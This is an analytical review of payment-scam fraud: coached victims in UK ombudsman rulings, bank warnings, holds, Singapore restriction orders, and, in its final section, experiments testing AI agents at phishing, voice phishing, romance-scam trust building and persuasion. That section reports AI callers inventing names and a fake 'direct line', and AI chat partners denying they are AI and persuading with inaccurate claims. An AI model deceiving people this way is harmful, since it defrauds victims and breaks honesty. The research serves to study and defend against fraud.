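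The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5528296* (2025) concerns Mr M, who received a text in late 2023 from someone pretending to have the wrong number. The conversation led to a romance and then a cryptocurrency investment, and he sent about £21,000 from his Santander account. When Santander questioned him, he said that family troubles had made him want to spread his savings across smaller institutions, and he volunteered convincing personal details. His messages to the fraudster showed that he would tell the bank whatever it wanted to hear. The ombudsman thought further reasonable questions would probably not have helped, and rejected his claim for a refund.

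Mrs D lost over £18,000 in an investment scam that seemed more believable because a close relative appeared to be investing successfully with the same scammer. She told several financial firms that she was acting alone apart from some help from the relative, and denied that anyone had asked her to download screen-sharing software. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5861491* (2026) attributes her answers to "a combination of coaching from the scammer and her own volition". The ombudsman found that Bank of Scotland should have asked her more questions, but that it didn't have to refund her because she would probably have misled it too.

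Mr H sent about £363,000 from his HSBC accounts to a woman he had met online, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6289751* (2026). His messages show that the two discussed how to avoid banks' questions. When HSBC questioned a later payment, he said it was for the daughter of a friend he had known for over 40 years. He told another bank that he was investing in a friend's furniture business.

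HSBC told Mr H that it wouldn't make the later payment unless he checked some details with his friend. He rang back about an hour later and said they had spoken. HSBC was still suspicious and stopped the payment, but it had only his word that the check had taken place. A bank gains little by asking a customer to verify a payment independently if the customer is willing to make up the result.

The ombudsman also rejected Mr H's claim. For at least the first two of the five disputed payments, HSBC had asked only what the money was for, and he had said it was an investment. The ombudsman thought Mr H would have given misleading answers to more detailed questions, since he did so on other occasions.

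These rulings decide who should bear the loss, based on a judgement about what the customer would probably have said. They don't establish whether better questions would have worked. Mrs D's representative argued that open-ended questions would have exposed the inconsistencies in her story. The ombudsman disagreed, and it is no longer possible to test who was right.

Victims may deny being coached even when the bank asks them directly. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6128391* (2026), a bank asked Miss Z whether she had received an unexpected call, for example from a police officer, whether anyone had told her to lie, and whether she was on the phone to someone else. She answered no each time, although the fraudster had told her to lie and was coaching her by phone as she spoke to the bank. She said the money was for a relative's tuition fees.

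A warning can fail even when it describes the fraud in detail. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6332340* (2026), Mrs B told Santander that she was putting money into a savings account. The employee described frauds in which a broker promises high returns on cryptocurrency and has people take out loans and move the money through accounts in their own names. Mrs B said this didn't apply to her and that she was "too scared" to invest in cryptocurrency. The ombudsman found that she and her husband had been coached extensively on how to respond.

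In both cases the bank asked about the right things, but the person answering wasn't independent of the fraudster. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5314565*, the ombudsman took a different view of Mr S, a NatWest customer. Mr S also believed in his investment, but he apparently had no reason to hide it. His messages contained no sign that the scammer had coached him to lie, so the ombudsman thought he would have told NatWest about the investment if the bank had called. He might then have looked up the firm and found the financial regulator's existing warning about it.

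### Small payments first

The fraudster first asked Katie for £200 towards his daughter's medical bills and soon paid it back, which looked like evidence of his honesty. He then asked for more, and she lost £4,000.

UK Finance reports an average of 9.7 payments per romance scam case in 2025, against about 1.5 per purchase scam case. It cites the high number as evidence that criminals build trust over time, usually starting with smaller amounts. The average alone can't show that the payments started small, because ten equal payments would produce much the same figure. FF News reports a similar average of 11 payments among customers of TSB, a British bank, but this doesn't show how the amounts changed either.

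Better evidence comes from *Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms. It found that fraudsters often began with low-value requests. These payments can also lead a firm to treat the payee as trusted, which makes it less likely to flag later payments to them. By the time the bank asks about a large payment, the customer may have months of experience that seems to contradict its warning.

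### What the psychology research supports

In October 2025 the Payment Systems Regulator published *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud*, a review of the psychology by the consultancy Axiom Economics. Axiom identifies four main weaknesses that fraudsters exploit and several smaller ones. The table lists the four main weaknesses and a smaller one relevant to early payments, with the kind of research Axiom cites for each.

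| Claim | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|
| People who badly need something are readier to believe an offer of it | General research on scarcity |
| People trust those who seem familiar or official | Studies of phishing and of older fraud victims |
| People judge a story by how typical it looks, not how likely it is | General research on judgement, and a paper on email fraud |
| People judge badly when rushed or emotional | General research on thinking and self-control |
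| After paying, people look for signs that they were right to pay | A 1969 marketing paper on consumers |

The claim about trust has the most support from research on fraud itself, although phishing is usually a much shorter deception than a romance scam. Axiom treats impulsivity as part of rushed thinking, but the paper it cites for impulsivity is about the "fraud triangle", a theory of why people commit fraud rather than why they fall for it.

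The last claim in the table is the most relevant to small early payments. In Axiom's example, a victim makes a small investment and starts to have doubts. The fraudster then shows them fake profits, which settle the doubts and make the victim readier to pay more. This is plausible, but Axiom cites no study of fraud victims to support it. Which? offers a similar explanation for why its interviewees pushed their doubts aside, but its researchers used the theory to interpret the interviews, so the interviews aren't a test of it.

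A simpler explanation for some of this behaviour is that the fraudster gave the victim false evidence, and the victim drew a reasonable conclusion from it. Someone who repays a loan does seem more trustworthy. If this is right, giving victims more time to think may not help much, because they would still be relying on the same false evidence. Haste clearly mattered in some of the cases Which? describes, but Axiom considers it a limited factor in investment and advance fee scams, which usually take longer.

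Axiom acknowledges that some findings about bias have failed to replicate in other samples or settings. It also says that relatively little research has examined which weaknesses are most common or whether the proposed remedies work outside experiments.

### How common is coaching?

Nobody appears to have counted how many victims fraudsters coach. The nearest figure comes from the FCA, which found evidence that victims gave intentionally misleading explanations in 42% of its 60 romance fraud cases. One victim gave the bank fabricated documents. The FCA says the victims were often under the fraudster's influence, but it counted misleading answers whether or not a fraudster had told the victim to give them.

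It can be hard to tell whether a scammer coached a victim to mislead the bank or the victim chose to do so. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5777407* (2025), Mr A told Bank of Scotland that nobody was helping him to invest, although a scammer had advised him to install remote access software, which the bank had detected. The ombudsman rejected his claim but didn't establish whether the scammer had told him to give that answer. Other victims may mislead the bank simply because they are embarrassed about an online relationship.

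The 42% could be too high or too low as an estimate for romance fraud generally. The FCA looked only at frauds that succeeded, so if honest answers help banks to stop payments, customers who gave misleading ones will be overrepresented. But the sample also seems to include customers whose bank never questioned them, so the share among those who were questioned may be higher. The figure shouldn't be applied to APP fraud as a whole, because someone who loses £100 on trainers that never arrive has probably not had to explain the payment to anyone.

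The only other evidence is individual cases and statements from banks. ANZ describes a "troubling rise" in coaching, and Regional Australia Bank's *Are you being coached?* refers to a growing number of such scams, but neither gives figures. Coaching may be spreading, or staff may have become better at recognising it. Banks also have an interest in drawing attention to it, because it suggests that customers' false answers, rather than the bank's weak controls, let the payments through.

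For *Payment Scams* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed nine banks and credit unions, two payment app companies and others who work against fraud. Financial institutions said it was difficult to stop victims from paying even after telling them about the scam. One said that if it refused a payment, the customer might close the account and move to a competitor. These interviews support what the British cases suggest, but the GAO didn't count coached victims, and it found no complete measure of how many Americans make payments because of scams.

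Coached victims are especially hard to count because many have reasons to hide what happened. They may be ashamed of having lied, and admitting it could cost them a refund. In the Payment Systems Regulator's 2025 survey of 506 people who said they had recently been victims of APP fraud, 26% hadn't reported it to anyone. Among those who never tried to get a refund, 32% thought the fraud was their own fault and 26% felt embarrassed. Most of the people surveyed had lost less than £200, so the results may not apply well to people who lied to a bank to protect a relationship and lost their savings.

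Others don't yet know that they are victims. Mr H's banks and other people told him they thought he was in a romance scam, but he kept sending money until another bank arranged for the police to speak to him. If a survey had reached him before then, he would presumably not have called himself a victim. A bank that believed his cover story would have recorded the payment as legitimate, so a more convincing cover story keeps the fraud out of the statistics for longer.

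Even after the victim reports the fraud, the bank's recordings may contain only the victim's false answers. The fraudster's instructions are more likely to be in the victim's messages, which the FCA found some firms collect. Researchers could compare those messages with the recorded calls across a large sample of cases. They would still miss instructions that fraudsters gave by phone, as Miss Z's fraudster did with at least some of his or her instructions.

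## What stops a payment once the payer believes the story?

A bank that suspects fraud can show the customer a warning, offer an easy way to cancel, have trained staff talk to them, call the police, delay the payment or refuse it. Unlike a warning, a refusal works even if the customer still trusts the fraudster. The stronger measures also do more harm when the payment is legitimate.

Warning screens are among the weakest measures, but they have the best evidence, which comes from a large randomised experiment. The evidence for police visits, holds and refusals is mostly counts of how often they were used and how much money they stopped. None of these figures separates out frauds in which criminals used AI.

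### Warnings and ways out

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested eight versions of a banking app on British adults. The Open Banking Implementation Entity, a standards body funded by Britain's largest current account providers, commissioned the study.

The researchers recruited 15,888 people through two online panels, and 8,958 of them completed all three payment tasks. The tasks were to pay an invoice for a new kitchen, buy a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and pay an overdue tax bill. For each participant, one request was fraudulent and contained signs that a careful reader could spot. The researchers randomised the app, the order of the tasks and which request was fraudulent, and gave participants an incentive to make the legitimate payments and avoid the fraudulent one.

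Four of the apps showed warnings much like those banks already used. The other four assessed each payment and showed warnings mainly on the risky ones. The researchers tested each design with messages about how much the customer could lose, with prominent buttons for cancelling, postponing or calling the bank, with both, and with neither. The table shows how many participants paid the fraudulent request.

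| Added to the app | Ordinary warnings | Warnings mainly on risky payments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | No significant change |
| Messages about loss | 18% | No significant change |
| Buttons | 10% | 4% |
| Messages and buttons | 8% | 6% |

Adding the messages about loss to the ordinary app cut fraudulent payments by 18%, while the buttons combined with risk-based warnings cut them by 81%. The buttons to cancel, postpone or call appeared together, so the results don't show which helped participants most.

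The messages also lost their effect quickly, with no significant effect when the fraud was the third task, after only two earlier payments. The buttons, combined with risk-based warnings, still worked at that point. They reduced fraudulent payments from 27% to 5% when the fraud came first and from 18% to 1% when it came third.

Akesson and colleagues suggest that a clear way to cancel helps customers who distrust the fraudster but can't bring themselves to stop. If so, "cancel" buttons mainly help people who already have doubts, because someone who fully believes the story has no reason to press one.

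The participants decided alone after reading the evidence for about seven minutes per task, and they knew from the instructions that some requests might be fake. A bank impersonator on the phone could have told them to expect the buttons and ignore them, as the caller did with Ruth's fraud warning. The 81% reduction shows that the design helps people judge a suspicious request on their own. The reduction would probably be smaller with a live persuader, but nobody appears to have measured this.

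Conditions in the experiment were also more favorable to the bank than those in real life. The app's risk assessment apparently flagged every fraudulent request, and even its less accurate version erred only by flagging honest ones. Of the people recruited, 44% did not complete all three tasks. The remaining groups were similar, so the comparison between apps is probably sound, but people who finish a long survey may read screens more carefully than most bank customers do.

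Participants also completed fewer legitimate payments in the app that stopped the most fraud, 50% compared with 57% in the ordinary app. Adding buttons to the ordinary app reduced the share of legitimate payments completed by 14 percentage points. Risk-based warnings without buttons raised it by 8 points, presumably because people saw fewer needless warnings, but did not significantly reduce fraud.

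The best design stopped four fifths of the fraud and cut honest payments by seven points, but a third of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent. If only ten payments in 100,000 were fraudulent and customers behaved as the participants did, the design would prevent about two fraudulent payments and about 7,000 honest ones. Real customers would surely give up fewer honest payments, since they haven't just read that some of their bills may be fake, and those who press "postpone" can pay later. Even so, the example shows why banks can't put a strong deterrent on every payment and have to choose which customers to interrupt.

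Good field trials would show how well these results apply to real payments, but none appear to be public. Akesson and colleagues explain that a trial in a live app might need many millions of payments, because frauds are rare and banks don't learn about all of them. A bank could use a smaller sample if it tested warnings only on payments it had already flagged. Some firms told Frontier Economics that they test different warnings by type of scam and size of payment, but their results don't seem to be available. In October 2025, Axiom's review for the Payment Systems Regulator still cited the 2023 experiment as the example of how to study the question.

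Axiom nevertheless recommends something close to the winning design, with fewer warnings that target riskier payments and offer clear options. It also points out that a warning at the payment stage may come late. A buyer who has chosen a laptop, negotiated with the seller and opened the banking app has mostly decided to pay, so a warning on the marketplace might do more good.

### When staff or the police talk to the payer

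Unlike a screen, a trained employee can ask a follow-up question, notice an inconsistency or ring back the next day. Around 12 of the 23 firms whose answers Frontier Economics classified had increased their direct contact with customers since 2023. Some had set up specialist teams to get customers to reconsider a story they believe, which the industry calls "breaking the spell".

Firms told Frontier Economics that talking a customer out of a scam payment can take several calls with experienced staff, sometimes lasting hours. Some customers still refuse to accept that they are dealing with a criminal. The firms thought conversation was often the most effective approach in these cases, but they gave no success rate.

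Santander named its team after the phrase. According to Santander's *Don't let scammers break your heart and your bank* (2024), the team most often handles romance scams, and resolves some cases within a day or a week. It stopped £5.2 million from reaching scammers in 2023, and £13.7 million in total since its launch in 2021. The Independent reports £3.5 million for one six-month period. Romance scams cost customers of all British banks £39.2 million in 2025, so these are substantial sums for one team, even though it also handles other scams.

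A team can help only if the bank notices the payment. One large bank told Frontier Economics that it had spent £3.6 million on expanding its APP fraud prevention capacity by 42%, partly so that staff could speak to more customers. By 2025 the bank was detecting 53% of scam payments by value before they went out. Even if its staff had persuaded every customer they spoke to, almost half of the money would still have gone out, and more would have if any of those customers insisted on paying.

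Banks can catch more fraud by questioning more customers. Another firm increased its weekly alerts by 207%, which it said helped raise the value of fraud it prevented by 193%. The extra alerts seem to have been nearly as productive as the earlier ones, but the firm didn't say how many honest customers it questioned.

Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect fraud can call the police. UK Finance reports that the scheme stopped £58.8 million in 2025 and led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests. Since it began, it has stopped £433 million and led to more than 81,000 calls and 1,662 arrests.

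These figures work out at about £4,900 stopped per call in 2025 and one arrest per 88 calls, compared with one per 49 over the life of the scheme. Arrests are probably rare because the fraudster is seldom nearby. Someone running an investment scam from another country is harder to catch than the roofers who waited outside the bank in their van.

The scheme also reaches few victims, because it depends on the customer visiting a branch, and most people who pay through an app never meet an employee who could call the police. Frontier Economics counted about 20,400 completed APP scams a month in the first year of the refund rule, or roughly 20 for every emergency call made under the scheme in 2025.

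A police officer may be able to persuade a payer to stop when a bank has failed. Mr H, the romance scam victim who misled HSBC, ignored his banks' warnings but stopped paying after the police spoke to him. An officer has no commercial interest in the customer's money, which weakens the claim that the bank is just trying to keep it. But this is one case, and the earlier warnings may have made him more receptive to the police.

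UK Finance and Santander report how much money they saved but not how many people paid anyway, which is the most important missing figure. Suppose one team persuades nine in ten of the victims it speaks to, and another persuades one in ten but speaks to far more of them. Both could report stopping £5 million, although only the first would have found a good way to change people's minds.

It would also help to know what the victims did next. A customer who agrees to cancel a payment may send the money from another bank that evening, after the fraudster explains away the warning. The first bank could still count the payment as prevented.

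The Singapore Police Force publishes a similar total. Its *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that police and their partners averted at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026 by intervening with victims at various stages of being scammed. Victims lost S$410.6 million over the same period. The averted sum is partly guesswork, because nobody can know how much more a victim would have sent. It also comes without a count of the people who kept paying.

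### Holding the payment

Since October 2024, British law has let banks delay a payment by up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The customer can't shorten the delay by insisting that the payment is genuine, but the payment will still go out at the end unless the bank refuses it.

How much a hold helps therefore depends on what the victim might learn while it lasts. Ruth discovered the fraud when she went to her branch for the appointment her caller had invented. A hold that lasted until then would probably have saved her money, because the caller needed her to pay before she could check his story with anyone else.

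A three-day delay would help someone like Mr H much less, because a fraudster who has spent months building a relationship can spend three more days reassuring the victim. Somebody has to use the delay to intervene, for instance by arranging a long conversation with the customer or investigating the payee.

Eight firms told Frontier Economics that they had introduced holds or pauses for risky payments since 2023. Six of the 12 firms that had not signed the earlier voluntary refund code had introduced or changed delays, compared with two of the 11 signatories. This fits with the refund rule giving non-signatories a new reason to act, although some may simply have been catching up.

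One of these firms had expected the refund rule to cost it as much as £15 million to £20 million a year. After it began holding flagged payments while it investigated them, its losses were about 50% below its forecast. But the firm also introduced new detection models, clearer name-check messages and other warnings, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the holds. The forecast may also have been too high.

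No usage figures for the 2024 power appear to be public. Frontier Economics asked firms about friction in payments, but the firms didn't provide comparable data on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. In a survey by British regulators, one firm said that it held more payments after the refund rule began, but had since become faster at resolving them and stopped fewer genuine ones. This is encouraging, but it is a single firm's account of its own performance.

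### Refusing the payment or restricting the account

A bank can refuse a payment without changing the customer's mind. Some British firms now block or limit whole categories of payment, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. One told Frontier Economics that it had long resisted such "blunt restrictions" but decided that growing risks made limits on cryptocurrency and international payments necessary.

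A refusal is a weak safeguard because it binds only one bank. HSBC stopped a payment by Mr H, but he had accounts elsewhere and kept sending money. A determined victim can also withdraw cash, borrow, or open an account with a bank that doesn't know about the earlier refusal.

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 tries to close these gaps by giving the decision to the police. They can issue a restriction order to banks if they judge it necessary to protect someone likely to transfer money to a scammer, hand over cash or borrow for the scammer's benefit. According to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025), the police consider whether the person has already sent money and is still in contact with the scammer.

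An order covers transfers, cash machines, credit and transactions at a bank counter. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) calls the people these orders are meant for "stubborn scam victims", who insist they are not being scammed despite the evidence. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* gives the example of a 64-year-old woman who lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover. The government argued that existing safeguards were inadequate because victims made most of the transfers themselves. Such transfers still featured in 80.8% of reported scams in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force.

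Police may use an order only as a last resort. It lasts 30 days, and they can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of about six months. The person can still withdraw money for living expenses, with police approval. The person can also appeal, but according to *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, the order stays in force during the appeal and the police commissioner's decision is final.

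The Act came into force on 1 July 2025. By 15 February 2026 the police had issued 12 orders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in effect. The police had lifted one because they judged the person was no longer at risk of paying the scammer, and two had ended after the maximum of five extensions.

In those last two cases, the police presumably still thought the account holders were at risk when they granted the final extension, about five months after the order began. The ministry doesn't report whether either person paid the scammer once the order ended. An order can keep money in an account for six months, but somebody still has to persuade the account holder in that time that it's a scam, and that may not have worked with these two people.

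Twelve orders are also far too few to have had much effect on national losses. Singapore recorded 16,821 scam cases in the first half of 2026, and losses were 17.9% lower than a year earlier. The Singapore Police Force credits many other measures for the drop, including action against online platforms and scam websites. The Act might also have some effect if the prospect of an order persuades people to listen, but there is no published evidence of this.

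### Should anyone override the payer?

The main objection to these powers is that adults are entitled to spend their own money, even foolishly. The Star understandably called Singapore's measures "intrusive" when the government introduced the bill. A restriction order stops someone from using their savings because the police disagree with them about a relationship or an investment.

Supporters can reply that a deceived person isn't getting what they chose. Someone who sends money to a fiancée doesn't want to give it to a criminal gang, so stopping the payment may serve their wishes better than letting it through. This is a good reply when the disagreement is about a fact the police can establish, such as whether the fiancée's photographs belong to somebody else.

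The case for a restriction order is less convincing when the payer understands the doubts and accepts the risk. Suppose a widower admits that the woman he met online may be lying, but says he would rather lose S$5,000 than abandon her if she is genuine. A restriction order would overrule his decision about how much to risk for the relationship. The police might answer that the fraudster created the hope that makes the gamble seem worthwhile. But by that standard, almost no choice a victim made could count as informed.

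The reply also assumes that the authorities are right. A person who insists there is no scam will sometimes be telling the truth, and under the Singapore Act the final appeal is to the head of the force that issued the order. The police have issued only 12 orders, which suggests that they have been cautious so far. We can't tell whether all 12 were justified, because neither the evidence nor an independent review of the cases appears to be public.

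An order is a serious burden even when the person can get money for living expenses. Ten of the 12 people had asked the police for money for daily needs, and the police approved their requests. A member of parliament asked about gentler restrictions, such as limiting transactions or letting regular bill payments continue. The Ministry of Home Affairs replied that banks would need to change their systems significantly, and that it had decided not to prioritise this.

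In Britain, the bank may have to refund the victim, so a customer who makes a payment may also be risking the bank's money. This gives the bank a stronger claim to a say in whether the payment goes through. But it also gives the bank a reason to block doubtful payments too readily, because a refund costs it more than an annoyed customer does.

A hold is easier to defend than a refusal because the bank can still release the payment later, whereas stolen money seldom comes back. Frontier Economics found that receiving firms returned only 16% of the value of scam claims under the refund rule. But even a short delay can do damage, particularly to businesses. One firm pointed out that stopping a company's payments could leave its staff unpaid, and other payers could lose a property purchase or hold up a supply chain.

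Nobody knows how often banks stop legitimate payments. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". A consumer organisation described a victim with very limited mobility who relied on online banking and suffered when her bank restricted it. Frontier Economics found limited evidence of serious wider harm, and the Financial Ombudsman Service reported relatively few complaints about delays. But many people who have to wait two days for a payment won't complain formally, so the low number of complaints is not good evidence that banks rarely make this mistake.

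The burden may also fall unevenly. One firm said it concentrated on elderly customers with large balances and people less comfortable with technology, to avoid inconveniencing everyone else. This may be a sensible way to find victims, and in the app experiment the buttons reduced fraud most among participants aged 55 and over. But participants aged 65 and over were already 23 percentage points less likely than the youngest group to complete honest payments, and only 3 points less likely to pay a fraudulent request. More friction could make some older people give up on payments they need to make.

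People seem willing to wait a little. In the Payment Systems Regulator's August 2025 survey, 83% of British adults agreed they were happy to accept slight delays if it meant their payments were secure and they were protected from fraud, as did 81% of recent fraud victims. This fits people's stated priorities when choosing how to pay, with 82% putting security among their top three factors and only 34% including speed.

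This is good support for short delays, but it was easy to agree with a statement offering protection in return for a "slight" inconvenience. The statement left out waits of several days and the chance that the bank would be wrong. Respondents were also thinking about fraud in general, whereas a customer who is sure that a payment is genuine may not think a delay protects them. The regulator didn't ask whether a bank should be able to refuse a payment that the customer insists on making.

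## How well can AI agents persuade and deceive people in these settings?

To do a human fraudster's work, an AI agent would need to write a message that gets a response, obtain information in a live phone call, build trust over days or weeks, and change what someone believes. Researchers have tested each of these abilities on human participants. The AI usually did at least as well as the people they compared it with, although in the largest phishing experiment a human expert's emails were much more effective than the AI's.

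### Getting a click

A phishing email imitates a legitimate message to get the recipient to click a link or hand over information. Spear phishing emails are tailored to one person, and writing them for thousands of people used to take too much work. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed more than 7,600 employees of a German university to test whether AI removes this limit.

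The system searched the web for an employee's email address, summarised what it found about the person, and wrote them a tailored email, such as a conference invitation. For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote to 100 employees, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received a generic email written by either a person or an AI.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
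|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives the first rate as 10.0%, because it divides those clicks by emails sent rather than emails delivered.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Most of the generic emails went to employees the researchers had found nothing about online, and only 3.2% of those employees clicked on the generic AI email. About 300 employees who did have some information online received the same email, and about 7% of them clicked. Compared with that group, personalisation raised the click rate by roughly half.

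The expert's lead over the AI is too large to be due to chance, even with only 99 emails delivered. But the researchers chose modest AI models that an attacker could run privately, so a stronger model might do better. All the rates also depend on the setting. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have made them more careful, and had arranged for the emails to bypass its spam filter.

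*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI matched human experts at phishing. Both got clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% for a control email. However, the experiment had only 101 participants across four groups, so it could easily have missed a large difference between the AI and the experts. The researchers first released these results in 2024, so the models they tested are older ones.

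A click shows only that somebody found an email believable enough to open a link. Some experiments don't measure clicks at all, only whether people say they would click. One of these, *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), tested 180 American workers and found 28% higher odds of a stated intention to click for each extra level of personalisation.

### Getting information over the phone

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most informative experiments on live calls. The researchers recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at a fictitious company. Each took three calls from AI callers, and in one the AI tried to obtain confidential information, such as a password or the chief executive's direct number.

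Of all participants, 124 (52%) gave the information away. Warnings made this much less likely. Of the 60 people asked only to act professionally, 46 disclosed the information, compared with 20 of the 60 who received the most explicit warnings.

The information was fictional, so participants had nothing to lose, and playing a helpful secretary may have made them more cooperative. The experiment also had no human callers, so it can't show whether the AI was better or worse than a person.

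After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. If they remembered correctly, at least a third of all participants gave confidential information to a caller they had recognised as AI. Recognising an AI voice therefore isn't much protection by itself, perhaps because many honest companies also use automated callers.

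Some participants tested the caller. When one asked whether it knew the chief executive's name, the AI invented a name and a history of meetings with him, and the participant ended the call. When another asked for a phone number, the AI said it understood the need for verification and made up a "direct line". An employee who rang a number like that would repeat Apache's mistake of calling the number on the fraudsters' own letterhead.

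*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 4,100 American adults. AI callers performed about as well as human scammers. The caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than any other factor, whether or not participants thought the caller was an AI. But participants heard recordings or read transcripts, so they could only say how they would respond. On a real call, the fraudster can answer objections and the target can hang up.

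### Recognising a cloned voice

The callers in the 2024 experiment used ready-made voices, but some frauds, such as the attempt on Ferrari, depend on imitating a particular person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes how Barrington and colleagues (2025) tested clones of real people's voices. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and they correctly identified whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), the test covered more than 200 speakers, so a few voices that were unusually easy to clone can't explain the result.

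People's accuracy at detecting AI voices varies between studies, and *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) finds that many studies put it between 60% and 80%. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. They often accepted AI voices as human and took many human voices for AI.

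Listeners in these tests knew that some of the voices were fake, which should have made them more alert than someone answering an ordinary call. But people may know a relative's voice far better than a stranger's. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested scam calls in familiar voices. The researchers cloned the voices of people's friends and relatives and made the calls appear to come from their numbers. Recipients found the calls highly persuasive, but with only seven pairs of participants, the study can't show how often such calls would work. The only immediate defence participants saw was agreeing on a secret codeword in advance.

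### Building trust over a week

In a romance or investment scam, the fraudster may talk to the victim for weeks before mentioning money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI could do this part of the scam. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to message two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was a person and the other an AI.

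Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks. The AI kept its messages short, paused before replying, made small typing errors and sometimes started conversations itself. At the end of the week, volunteers gave it higher trust scores than the human. Each partner then asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

Those percentages represent ten people and four people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and a professional scammer would probably have done better.

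When the AI forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, it apologised for being forgetful and the volunteer accepted this. One volunteer suspected that the answers were too kind to be human, but checked only by asking the partner whether they were using AI. The AI replied that it was typing between work tasks, and the volunteer believed it. Gressel and colleagues also asked three leading AI models, each instructed to pose as a person, whether they were AI. None admitted it in any trial.

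After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, since people can reinterpret oddities once they know an AI was involved. But the oddities had to be there already, so the volunteers must have had enough information to tell the partners apart, and didn't use it because they had no reason to think either was an AI.

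A week is short for a romance scam, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger. The AI models in the experiment were well behind the best available by late 2026, so its results may understate what an agent could do now.

### Changing a belief

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held almost 19,000 text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders shifted these ratings, relative to a neutral chat, and how many more points the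 AI shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped to choose the topics, had paid time for research and could win up to £1,000. They still lost their second attempt after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

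The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. When more of the claims were false, participants were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up.

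This matters for fraud because an AI that poses as a person has to give up much of its advantage. The AI in the WhatsApp experiment wrote messages of 10 to 30 words and waited before sending them, because long, instant replies would have looked suspicious. People expect an assistant they know to be AI to give long answers within seconds, so it could present dozens of claims in favour of a payment without seeming strange.

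People can change their opinion without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional canvassers by about 7p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, but they may not be at their most persuasive when typing to strangers.

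Donating is closer to payment fraud than answering a survey is, but participants gave at most £1, which they had just received, to a real charity. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that written appeals by AI raised only slightly more than appeals by people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied widely between studies, largely with the context. An AI that can reply to objections may therefore have a bigger advantage than one that writes a single message.

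The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. This may not matter much to a fraudster, since the victim only has to believe the story until the money has gone. An agent could also keep talking to the victim until then, whereas nobody in these experiments had a second conversation about the same topic designed to reinforce the first.

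### Has anyone tested an AI persuader against an independent check?

None of these experiments tested whether people prepared by an AI with a false story would check it with an honest source, and no published experiment appears to have done so. A proper test would have an AI prepare people in this way, give them a way to reach an honest source, and measure how many made the check, asked a useful question and acted on the answer. It would also need a comparison group that the AI had not prepared.

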